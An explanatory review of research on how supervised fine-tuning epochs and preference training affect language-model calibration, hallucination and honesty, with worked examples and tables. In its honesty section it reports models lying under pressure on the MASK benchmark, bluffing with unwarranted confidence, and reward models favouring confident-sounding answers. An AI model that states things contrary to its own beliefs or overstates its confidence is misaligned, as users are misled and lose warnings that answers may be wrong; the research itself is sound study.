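Average confidence in wrong answers rose throughout training, but this can happen even if a model stays perfectly calibrated. For example, a model might give every answer, right or wrong, a confidence of 0.60 and get 60% right, then later give every answer 0.90 and get 90% right. The researchers cite the rise as further evidence that models do not learn to be calibrated, but the rise in ECE is better evidence. In one of their later experiments, a fine-tuned T5 judged whether one sentence followed from another. It was right 86.5% of the time with an average confidence of 94.9%, and its confidence averaged 96.5% on right answers and 84.1% on wrong ones.

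In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked ECE during general instruction tuning, the kind of SFT that produces a chat assistant. They trained LLaMA 7B for three epochs on either Alpaca, a set of examples generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, which was written by volunteers. After each epoch, they tested the model's confidence in the next token of ordinary text, in the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and in its answers to multiple-choice questions.

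ECE was almost always worse after more epochs, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration more than fine-tuning on the same number of OpenAssistant examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because Alpaca's examples are more alike, though they describe this as mostly intuition.

On the multiple-choice questions, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, perhaps because it had learned to follow the instructions. Its ECE then rose rapidly over later epochs. Comparing only the base model with the final checkpoint would not have shown this reversal.

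The damage depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, made ECE visibly worse as epochs increased. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, ECE often rose by only about 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked a different model, Pythia 1.4B, through pretraining. Its ECE on ordinary text dropped early and stayed low while accuracy continued to improve, so long training does not in itself harm calibration. The contrast fits the generalization-gap account, in which calibration starts to worsen when a model trains repeatedly on a small set of examples.

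### Examples the model can already answer

One reason datasets differ may be how many of their questions the model can already answer. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* trained Llama 3 8B on six equal-sized mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar science questions. Calibration generally got worse as the share of familiar questions rose, both on similar test questions and on two other benchmarks. Even a mixture with one familiar question in five led to worse calibration than a mixture with none.

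Discrimination also got worse. After 600 steps on unfamiliar questions, the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 77% after the same training on familiar questions.

Removing a quarter of the familiar questions improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. The researchers instead softened the training targets for familiar examples, using methods such as label smoothing.

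These findings agree with Chen, Raventós and colleagues' result on easy problems and suggest a simple explanation for the effect of repetition. An example unfamiliar in the first epoch becomes familiar in later ones, so each extra epoch trains the model on a larger share of questions it can already answer. Neither study tested this explanation directly, since a memorized answer may differ from one the model learned in pretraining.

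*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) provides newer evidence on repeated facts. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to propose chemical formulas for a materials-science task. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and used each formula's frequency as the model's confidence in it. They also varied the monofact rate, the share of facts that occur only once in the training data.

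After one epoch, ECE was about the same at every monofact rate. After three and five epochs, it rose with the monofact rate, so repetition raised calibration error the most when many facts occurred only once. This may be because the model must learn such a fact from repeated copies of a single example, while other facts appear in several contexts. That would fit Sheikh's finding that repeating the same solutions did harm but training on varied solutions to the same problems did not.

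This study gives more direct evidence about answer-level calibration than the token tests by Zhu and colleagues, because it measures how often the model proposes a formula, whatever words surround it. Its confidence estimates are coarse, changing only in steps of one sixteenth. The model had also been through OpenAI's full post-training before the experiment, so it may respond to extra epochs differently from a base model.

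### What changes along with the epochs

In most of these studies, the conditions differ in more than the number of epochs. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. LoRA also trains far fewer weights, so the LoRA model may have fit its training examples less closely. Comparing checkpoints with the same training loss would show whether LoRA protects calibration or only delays the damage.

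The learning-rate schedule matters too. Zhu and colleagues reduced the rate during the run, so their third epoch changed the model less than it would have at the full rate. The ten-epoch runs in *Confident in a Confidence Score* used a constant rate. Ren, Wang and colleagues found in experiments on reasoning that the schedule can determine whether a long run does general harm.

The amount of training in an epoch also varies widely between studies. If Zhu and colleagues cut Alpaca down to OpenAssistant's 11,000 examples, their three epochs took about 260 updates. Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained T5 for up to 225,000 steps on one task. A statement such as "calibration worsens after the third epoch" therefore does not carry over from one training recipe to another.

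The likelihood optimum would be a better reference point, but neither Zhu and colleagues nor Chen, Raventós and colleagues report the epoch at which validation loss was lowest. Their results show what happens as training continues, but not how much of the change came after the optimum.

No published study appears to vary the number of epochs in general instruction tuning and measure both human preference and ECE at each checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues come closest, but they did not ask people to judge the answers. Ouyang and colleagues had human ratings and validation loss for InstructGPT's sixteen-epoch recipe but did not report ECE for each epoch. An inexpensive experiment could fill this gap by extending a run as small as Zhu and colleagues' to more epochs, recording validation loss, and having people compare the answers from each checkpoint.

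## How much calibration is lost in post-training, and how much of that comes from supervised fine-tuning?

Most calibration studies compare a base model with the finished assistant, and they usually find a large loss of calibration. The few studies that separate the stages of post-training disagree about how much of that loss comes from supervised fine-tuning.

### GPT-4 and the number 97

The best-known comparison is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the four options. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

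An ECE of 0.074 sounds modest, but counting all four options compresses the scale. Suppose a model gives one option 100% and the others 0%, and is right a fraction a of the time. A quarter of its probabilities are 1, and these are too high by 1 − a. The other three quarters are 0, and these are too low by (1 − a)/3. Its ECE is therefore

¼(1 − a) + ¾ × (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2

or half its error rate. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the full test, and at that accuracy a model that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of 0.068. If OpenAI's subset was about as hard as the full test, post-training had made GPT-4 close to certain of nearly everything it answered. Its accuracy had hardly changed, since the base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. OpenAI published almost nothing about the training itself, so the diagrams cannot show which stage was responsible.

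In 2022, members of an online AI alignment forum debated a similar case, in which one of OpenAI's models strongly favored 97 when asked for a random number. Some first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback. Others suspected too much fine-tuning, and one pointed out that OpenAI had reported continuing to train its models after they began to overfit.

The model, text-davinci-002, had not been through reinforcement learning. OpenAI later disclosed that it had used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labelers had scored seven out of seven. Ordinary SFT can therefore produce this kind of certainty. But OpenAI did not say how many epochs it had used, and training on highly rated outputs introduces human preferences even without reinforcement learning.

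That kind of selection can distort probabilities even at the likelihood optimum. Suppose a model gives claim A a probability of 70% and claim B 30%, and these match how often each is right. Labelers give the top score to 60% of the samples that assert A but only 20% of those that assert B. Claim A then makes up 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.06), or 87.5%, of the selected examples. A model minimizes log loss by matching the frequencies in those examples, so at the optimum it will give A a probability of 87.5%, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

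Asking for a random number also differs from asking GPT-4 exam questions because there is no single correct answer. A model that nearly always picks 97 has lost variety without becoming overconfident about any fact.

### Six pairs of models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a wider comparison on MMLU, using the base and post-trained versions of six models. They took the probability of the answer letter as the model's confidence. They tested each post-trained model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the chat format, in which markers label each passage as the user's or the assistant's. These are the models that lost the least and the most calibration:

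| Model | Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 74.0% | 0.057 |
| | Post-trained, plain prompt | 78.6% | 0.080 |
| | Post-trained, chat format | 79.3% | 0.109 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | 49.5% | 0.062 |
| | Post-trained, plain prompt | 57.0% | 0.384 |
| | Post-trained, chat format | 58.1% | 0.421 |

Averaged over all six models, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format brought the total rise in ECE to 15.8 points. The format accounts for about a sixth of that rise, and post-training for the rest.

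The rise varied widely between models. With the plain prompt, it ranged from 2 to 32 points, and the average would be 9.3 points without Gemma 3 4B. In all three model families, the smaller model lost more calibration than the larger one. An average is therefore a poor guide to how much calibration a particular model loses in post-training.

These errors probably cover only the option that each model chose, although the paper describes them as covering all four, as in OpenAI's diagrams. The paper gives the post-trained Gemma 3 4B a Brier score of 0.381 with the plain prompt. At 57% accuracy, a Brier score averaged over four options could not exceed about 0.32 if the probabilities add up to 1. If the errors do cover only the chosen option, a model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate.

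On that reading, both Gemma models had reached the limit. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B got 41.9% of questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.421, and Gemma 3 27B got 25.5% wrong and had an ECE of 0.245. They must have given almost every answer a probability near 100%. Llama 3.1 70B, with an error rate of 20.7% and an ECE of 0.109, was about halfway to the limit. GPT-4's ECE rose by 6.7 points, but its scale was half as long, so it would be wrong to conclude that these models lost more than twice as much calibration as GPT-4.

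A model's certainty can also depend on the question's wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions. Combining answers across rewordings did little to improve the base model's calibration, which was already good on each wording separately. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording. For example, a model might give 95% to one answer when asked "Who invented the telephone?" and 95% to another when asked "Who was the telephone's inventor?" Its uncertainty is visible only when both questions are asked. The paper suggests that post-training may cause a form of overfitting, but Llama 2's chat version had been through both SFT and reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which one caused the effect.

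### When the answer is labeled as the model's own

The chat format has a more specific effect on confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn.

Models gave higher confidence to answers labeled as their own. The average gap was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for confidence stated in words. Calibration was also worse, with average ECE higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The confidence gap varied greatly between models. For confidence stated in words, it was 46 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also showed gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods.

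Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users, should have the opposite effect and make a model more confident in the user's answers. The researchers attribute the observed effect, which they call ownership bias, to the model implicitly trusting whatever it appears to have generated.

When asking for a percentage, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other, so some of the difference may come from that word. The multiple-choice experiment also attributed every option to the model in turn, including options it would never have chosen. However, the researchers found the same pattern on mathematics problems and open questions.

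SFT may help create this bias. In its examples, the assistant's turn nearly always contains an answer that the developer considered good, while the user's turn may contain anything. A model could learn from these examples that text labeled as the assistant's is usually right. More epochs might strengthen this association, but no experiment has tracked ownership bias across checkpoints.

### Does it help to ask for a percentage?

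A post-trained model's stated confidence might be reliable even if its token probabilities are not. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

The results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to contradict this. For confidence stated as a percentage, the average ECE was already high in their base models, at 0.39, and rose to 0.61 in the post-trained models with the chat format. For confidence expressed in words, it rose from 0.34 to 0.50. The token probabilities of the same post-trained models had an average ECE of only 0.22.

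These figures cover different sets of answers, though. For stated confidence, the researchers asked about all four options, three of which are always wrong. An ECE of 0.61 corresponds to an average stated confidence of about 86% when 25% of the options are right. Suppose a model states 86% for every option. The answers it would choose are right about 73% of the time, so the gap for those answers is 0.13. That is better than 0.22, which would agree with Tian and colleagues. But a model that always states 86% gives its user no way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

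Newer measurements support this reading. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three post-trained models for the probability that their answers were correct, using five sets of questions. The models' stated confidence had a lower ECE than their token probabilities in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but it was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.15 and 0.48.

### Separating the stages

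To measure the effect of SFT, researchers need a checkpoint from after SFT and before preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the model after SFT, and that SFT model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They drew 50 answers to each question and measured answer-level calibration. The base and SFT models were both fairly well calibrated, while the DPO model was clearly miscalibrated.

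We would expect this from their theorem about log loss, since SFT minimizes a proper loss and DPO does not. It also fits their broader survey of more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. In that survey, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and post-trained models were often overconfident.

However, the SFT was short. The model card, Hugging Face's *zephyr 7b sft full*, records one epoch of 1,090 steps on about 200,000 ChatGPT-generated conversations. The training loss (0.908) and validation loss (0.935) were close, as expected when nearly every example is new to the model. This experiment shows that SFT can leave answer-level calibration largely intact, but it does not test training past the likelihood optimum.

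Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, blame instruction tuning for most of the damage. They blame synthetic data in particular, because Alpaca did more harm in their experiment than OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. OpenAI's GPT-3 generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 175 starting tasks. When Zhu and colleagues converted the responses in both datasets into numerical representations of their meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters and OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly.

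Zhu and colleagues compared only one synthetic set with one human set, so they cannot tell whether the difference in calibration came from who wrote the examples or from how similar the examples were. The Mistral experiment suggests that synthetic authorship was not the cause, because its examples were also synthetic, yet the SFT model stayed fairly well calibrated. Similarity among the examples and repeated training on them are more likely causes, although the two experiments also used different base models and measures of confidence.

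Zhu and colleagues also trained the Alpaca-tuned model for three epochs with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and found no significant further harm to calibration. They concluded that RLHF might be harmless for a model that is already instruction-tuned. The evidence for this is weak because they used LoRA to save computation, and LoRA had also done little damage in their SFT experiments. LoRA may therefore explain the result better than RLHF does. They also trained their reward model on rankings from GPT-4 rather than from people.

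The clearest numbers for each stage come from Tan and colleagues, who tested Olmo 2 7B, a model whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These are the ECEs on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Source of confidence | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
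| Stated probability | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Token probabilities became less calibrated at each stage, while the other two measures improved. A researcher could therefore use the same checkpoints to argue that preference training harms calibration or that it helps. Tan and colleagues say stated confidence gave weak results after SFT and DPO because it depends on how well a model follows instructions. If so, the later stages may have made the model better at giving a probability when asked without making it better at judging its own answers.

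Average token probability is also an imperfect measure, because it can rise when only the wording has changed. In the earlier Darwin example, the two tokens of "Charles Darwin" had an average probability of 0.875, and the model's total confidence in the claim was 0.91. If SFT teaches the model to give the full name nearly always, the two token probabilities might become 0.91 and 0.99. The average would then rise to 0.95, while confidence in the claim would stay at 0.91. Tan and colleagues asked for brief answers and gave five examples in each prompt, which limits this effect but does not remove it.

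Their third measure groups answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, and shows a large error after SFT. But it uses samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5, which agree more often than the model's own probabilities imply. It also derives confidence from the entropy of the groups, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and such a score need not match accuracy even in a good model. So this result does not refute the finding that SFT left Mistral's answers fairly well calibrated.

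| Study | Model | SFT epochs | Source of confidence | After SFT | After later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 1 | Agreement among 50 samples | Fairly well calibrated | Clearly worse |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 1 to 3 | Probability of one token | Usually worse with each epoch | Little change |
| Tan and colleagues | Olmo 2 7B | Not given | Average token probability | ECE of 0.163 | ECE of 0.212 |

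The pattern could arise because SFT harms token probabilities more than the probabilities of claims, or because one epoch is safe and several are harmful. The three studies differ in both the kind of probability measured and the number of epochs, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

### Why preference training raises confidence

The case against preference training rests on a well-understood mechanism as well as on measurements. In its usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The best solution gives each answer *y* the probability

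P(y) = P_SFT(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same solution but learns it directly from pairs of answers.

Suppose the SFT model assigns a probability of 0.70 to one claim and 0.30 to another, and both probabilities are well calibrated. The reward model scores the first claim one point higher. With β = 0.5, the odds in favor of the first claim grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.95. With β = 0.2, it rises to more than 0.99. Such claims are still right only 70% of the time. The optimization has worked as intended, because the objective rewards answers that people prefer and gives no reward for keeping the second claim at 0.30.

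*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) uses "preference collapse" for an extreme form of this, in which the model concentrates on the kind of answer people favor and neglects alternatives that could also be right. The preference-trained models in that paper had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20.

In some cases the effect is close to a change of temperature. If the reward is proportional to the log probability that the SFT model gave an answer, r(y) = c × ln P_SFT(y), the formula gives the SFT model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + c/β. This is the same as dividing its temperature by 1 + c/β, so multiplying the temperature by that number would restore the original probabilities exactly.

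A test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) fits this account. A model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked very miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on several tasks. On a question with two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86. Since the same temperature worked for all the tasks, most of the damage in that model was probably uniform sharpening. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature cannot fix.

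A biased reward model can add to the problem. According to a summary by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. A language model trained on those scores learns to express high confidence. This error comes from what the reward model learned, so it could occur even if the optimization preserved every other probability.

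This bias should make stated confidence less well calibrated, but in Olmo 2 its calibration improved after DPO. Both findings can hold if the model's improved ability to follow the request outweighed any bias, or if Olmo 2's preference data contained little of it. Tan and colleagues did not examine either possibility. Biased rewards are therefore a plausible cause of overconfidence in some assistants, but they may not outweigh other effects in every assistant.

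### How much of the loss belongs to SFT?

The Olmo 2 checkpoints allow a rough division. When Tan and colleagues had the base model score the finished model's answers to the trivia questions, its average token probabilities had an ECE of 0.027. Taking that as a stand-in for the base model's own error, ECE rose by 0.185 over the whole of post-training:

| Stage | Rise in ECE | Share of the total |
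|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.136 | 73% |
| DPO | 0.033 | 18% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.016 | 9% |

SFT's share depends on the stand-in used for the base model's error on its own answers. If that error was really 0.10, the share falls to 56%. If the base model was perfectly calibrated, the share is 77%, the most these figures allow. This accounting also favors SFT because it comes first. ECE has an upper limit, so a stage that follows a large increase has less room to add its own.

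Post-training may not have caused all of the finished model's calibration error. On three harder sets of questions, the finished Olmo 2 had ECEs of 0.36 to 0.45, while the base model, scoring the same answers, had ECEs of 0.16 to 0.23. At least by this measure, roughly half of the error was present before post-training. The common claim that base models are well calibrated holds for MMLU and ordinary trivia but is less certain elsewhere.

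For Mistral 7B, by contrast, SFT's share of the loss would be small, because SFT left answer-level calibration fairly good and DPO did most of the damage. Neither result is wrong, but the Olmo 2 figures are more relevant to a developer who filters outputs by token probability, and the Mistral result is more relevant to one who checks whether repeated answers agree.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of post-training as a whole because they measure calibration differently. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) varied the models, tasks, calibration metrics and methods of extracting confidence. Alignment did not always worsen calibration in the first analysis, but it consistently did under stricter conditions. This supports the claim that post-training harms calibration, but it does not show how much of the harm comes from SFT and how much from later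 stages.

Developers could settle much of this by publishing calibration figures for each training stage, but they have mostly stopped publishing any. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports included calibration, although all gave results on dozens of other tests. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. GPT-4's diagrams from 2023 remain the main example of a leading developer publishing calibration before and after post-training, so outsiders can't tell whether current post-training methods do as much damage.

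It is even harder to determine how much of the loss comes from extra epochs. The Mistral model was trained for only one epoch, and Tan and colleagues tested a single SFT checkpoint of Olmo 2. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of epochs and found that ECE rose from one epoch to the next. This is the best evidence that part of the loss from SFT comes from training too long, although they did not locate the likelihood optimum.

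## Does overtrained supervised fine-tuning make a model less honest?

Extra epochs of fine-tuning can make a model state more falsehoods, mainly when the training answers contain facts it did not learn in pretraining. But a model can lose calibration without stating more falsehoods or contradicting its own beliefs. OpenAI's SFT model, trained for sixteen epochs, invented facts less often than its base model.

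### False answers, bluffs and lies

Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in 2022. A model whose training text ends in 2021 will give Nur-Sultan as the capital, which is false but matches its training text.

Suppose someone asks when a minor poet was born. The model spreads its probability over many years, with 10% on 1871, and writes "She was born in 1871." This is a bluff even if the year is right, because the flat statement conveys far more confidence than 10%.

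Finally, suppose a model answers "about 11%" when asked directly for the US poverty rate in 2020. When asked to draft a speech for an official who would like a lower figure, it writes that the rate was below 5%, which contradicts what it otherwise indicates it believes.

MASK measures only this last failure, so neither the outdated capital nor the guessed birth year would count as a lie. Ren and colleagues found that ten leading models from early 2025 or earlier lied in 27% to 63% of test cases. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its answers matched MASK's classifications 84% of the time.

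Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12 percentage points without changing its weights. How often a model lies therefore depends partly on its instructions. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the MASK benchmark's six kinds of prompt include requests to make up statistics and to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. SFT on examples that comply with such requests could teach a model to comply too, and extra epochs might strengthen the habit. No published study appears to have run MASK on successive checkpoints from one fine-tuning run, so it is unknown whether extra epochs have this effect.

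### What a loss of calibration implies

Suppose that on each of many questions, a model gives one claim a probability of 70% and a rival claim 30%, and the favored claim is right 70% of the time. Extra training then raises the favored claim to 99% without changing anything else. If we sample answers at temperature 1, the two versions behave as follows:

| | Calibrated | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the favored claim | 0.70 | 0.99 |
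| Answers that are false | 42% | 30% |
| Pairs of answers that disagree | 42% | 2% |
| Sets of three answers that all agree | 37% | 97% |

The sharpened model is badly miscalibrated but makes fewer false statements, because it seldom asserts the less likely claim. However, the user loses a warning that an answer may be wrong. Someone who asks the calibrated model the same question twice will often get two different answers and know to check, while the sharpened model almost always gives the same answer again.

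A loss of calibration like this one therefore means that the model is overconfident. This misleads users only if they can see the overconfidence, through a displayed probability, repeated answers or the model's wording. The confidence a model expresses in words may be better or worse calibrated than its token probabilities. Miscalibration does not imply lying, because the overconfident model still asserts the claim to which it assigns the highest probability.

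Sharpening could raise a model's measured rate of lying on MASK without making it more willing to mislead. MASK counts a model as holding a belief only if it answers the same neutral question consistently. A model that became more confident would pass this check more often, so more of its false statements under pressure would count as lies.

### Training on facts the model does not know

The main reason to expect extra epochs to cause false statements is that the example answers, written by people and other models, can contain facts that the model in training has not learned. If an answer gives the birthplace of an obscure engineer, for instance, a model without this fact can reproduce it only by memorizing it. Several researchers, including John Schulman of the InstructGPT team, have suggested that such examples teach a model to make confident statements without grounds.

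Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (hallucinations are plausible but false statements). They used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and short factual questions, such as where a town is located. They first estimated what the model knew by collecting 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts. They classed a fact as highly known if the model's greedy answer was right with every prompt, maybe known if it was right with only some prompts, weakly known if only randomly sampled answers were ever right, and unknown if no answer was right.

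The researchers then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They compared the checkpoint that was most accurate on held-out questions, usually after five to ten epochs, with the one from epoch 50, when the model could reproduce every training answer. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and at the earlier checkpoint it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones.

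The table shows accuracy on new questions, which the model had to answer from what it learned in pretraining:

| Facts in the training set | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early stop | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
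| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

Fine-tuning for 50 epochs on facts the model already knew well did almost no harm, but 50 epochs on unknown facts made it wrong on nearly half of the questions it had once answered reliably. In a separate test, removing the unknown facts from mixed training sets made almost no difference at the early checkpoint but a large difference after 50 epochs. The damage therefore requires both unfamiliar facts and enough training to memorize them.

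Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a regression over all their checkpoints:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should cost about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, which is the same amount.

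This is the closest existing test of whether extra epochs cause false assertions, and it shows that they can, but the fall was under two points for the natural mixture. The study used one model and short answers, and the researchers chose the early checkpoint by accuracy rather than validation loss, so the likelihood optimum may have come sooner. A developer who tracked accuracy on such questions would have stopped in time, but the danger is greater for developers who pick a checkpoint by how good its answers look.

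### Early stopping does not prevent bluffing

Early stopping preserved the model's accuracy on known facts, but it did not train the model to decline questions about unknown ones. The model trained on the natural mixture answered 1.8% of unknown test questions correctly at the early checkpoint and 2.5% after 50 epochs. The model trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts answered every question at both points.

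Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the training answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". They report accuracy among the questions answered, from which we can work out what happened across all questions:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Checkpoint | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | Early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The correct fact | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
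| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

What the training answers teach a model to do when it lacks a fact affects its honesty far more than the number of epochs. Stopping early reduced wrong answers by about 4 points, while changing the training answers reduced them by 35 to 40 points. With the changed answers, the long training run did little harm. But the change also reduced right answers by 4 to 7 points, because the model sometimes declined questions it could have answered.

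Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that cannot connect an unfamiliar question with its answer can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. It then makes the same kind of blind guess when given a new unfamiliar question.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the model favored the right letter when the question was familiar. As questions became less familiar, its probabilities moved toward 50% each for B and C, whatever the right answer was.

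They also fine-tuned the model on trivia questions, with "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar ones. On questions outside the training data, it then gave this answer mainly when they were unfamiliar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, the model gave that answer equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones. The base model must therefore already have some signal of which questions are unfamiliar, and SFT can teach it either to express that uncertainty or to hide it by guessing.

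This explanation does not require overtraining. The blind guess minimizes log loss when a model cannot do better, so a model may learn it by the time training reaches the likelihood optimum. The guess can also be well calibrated. If the answer is B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half, giving each letter 50% is perfectly calibrated. A model that spreads its probability over a hundred plausible birth years may also be well calibrated, but every answer sampled from it still states one year as a fact.

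### Guessing or forgetting?

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that memorizing unknown facts makes a model wrong about things it used to know because the model learns a general habit of answering without grounds. In support, they found that memorizing such facts also lowered accuracy on seven types of question that were absent from the training set. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

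Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the experiment with newer models, including Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model memorized the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

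Kaplan and colleagues then trained the model on invented facts about places with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The model forgot sharply more as the number of facts about realistic names grew, but it forgot almost nothing even after training on a million facts about random codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, it gave wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. If SFT taught a general habit of guessing, both kinds of facts should have done similar harm. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

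Two other results fit this explanation. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and froze the rest of the network. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the held-out facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites Sun and colleagues' finding that after a model learns new facts, the names in the answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

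The experiment with random codes is strong evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence about guessing. Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model had answered correctly before, whereas a habit of guessing would show mainly on questions it could never answer. Codes also look different from names, so a model could learn to guess about codes without changing how it answers questions about real places. Interference may well explain the lost knowledge, while the blind guessing that Kang and colleagues describe explains how a model answers when it lacks the knowledge.

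Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge whether a model is being dishonest when it says Milan is in Greece. The model may be sincerely wrong because it has lost the fact that Milan is in Italy. It is bluffing if it still has the fact, or has some sign that it lacks it, and answers Greece anyway.

### Ordinary instruction data

Developers rarely fine-tune an assistant on thousands of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca and tested it on facts it could state correctly before this training. The second column shows how often a language model judge preferred its answers to a reference on held-out prompts at epoch 4, when that rate peaked. The last column shows factual accuracy at the end of training.

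| Model | Preferred by the judge | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| SFT with self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| SFT of attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Ordinary SFT ended with factual accuracy 7.4 points below the best in any run, 86.9%, even though its answers had become more appealing than the base model's. Self-distillation, which adds a penalty for moving away from an earlier checkpoint's probabilities, did better on both measures, so making answers more appealing did not require losing that much accuracy. However, the two measures come from different points in training, so they do not show how accurate the preferred checkpoint was.

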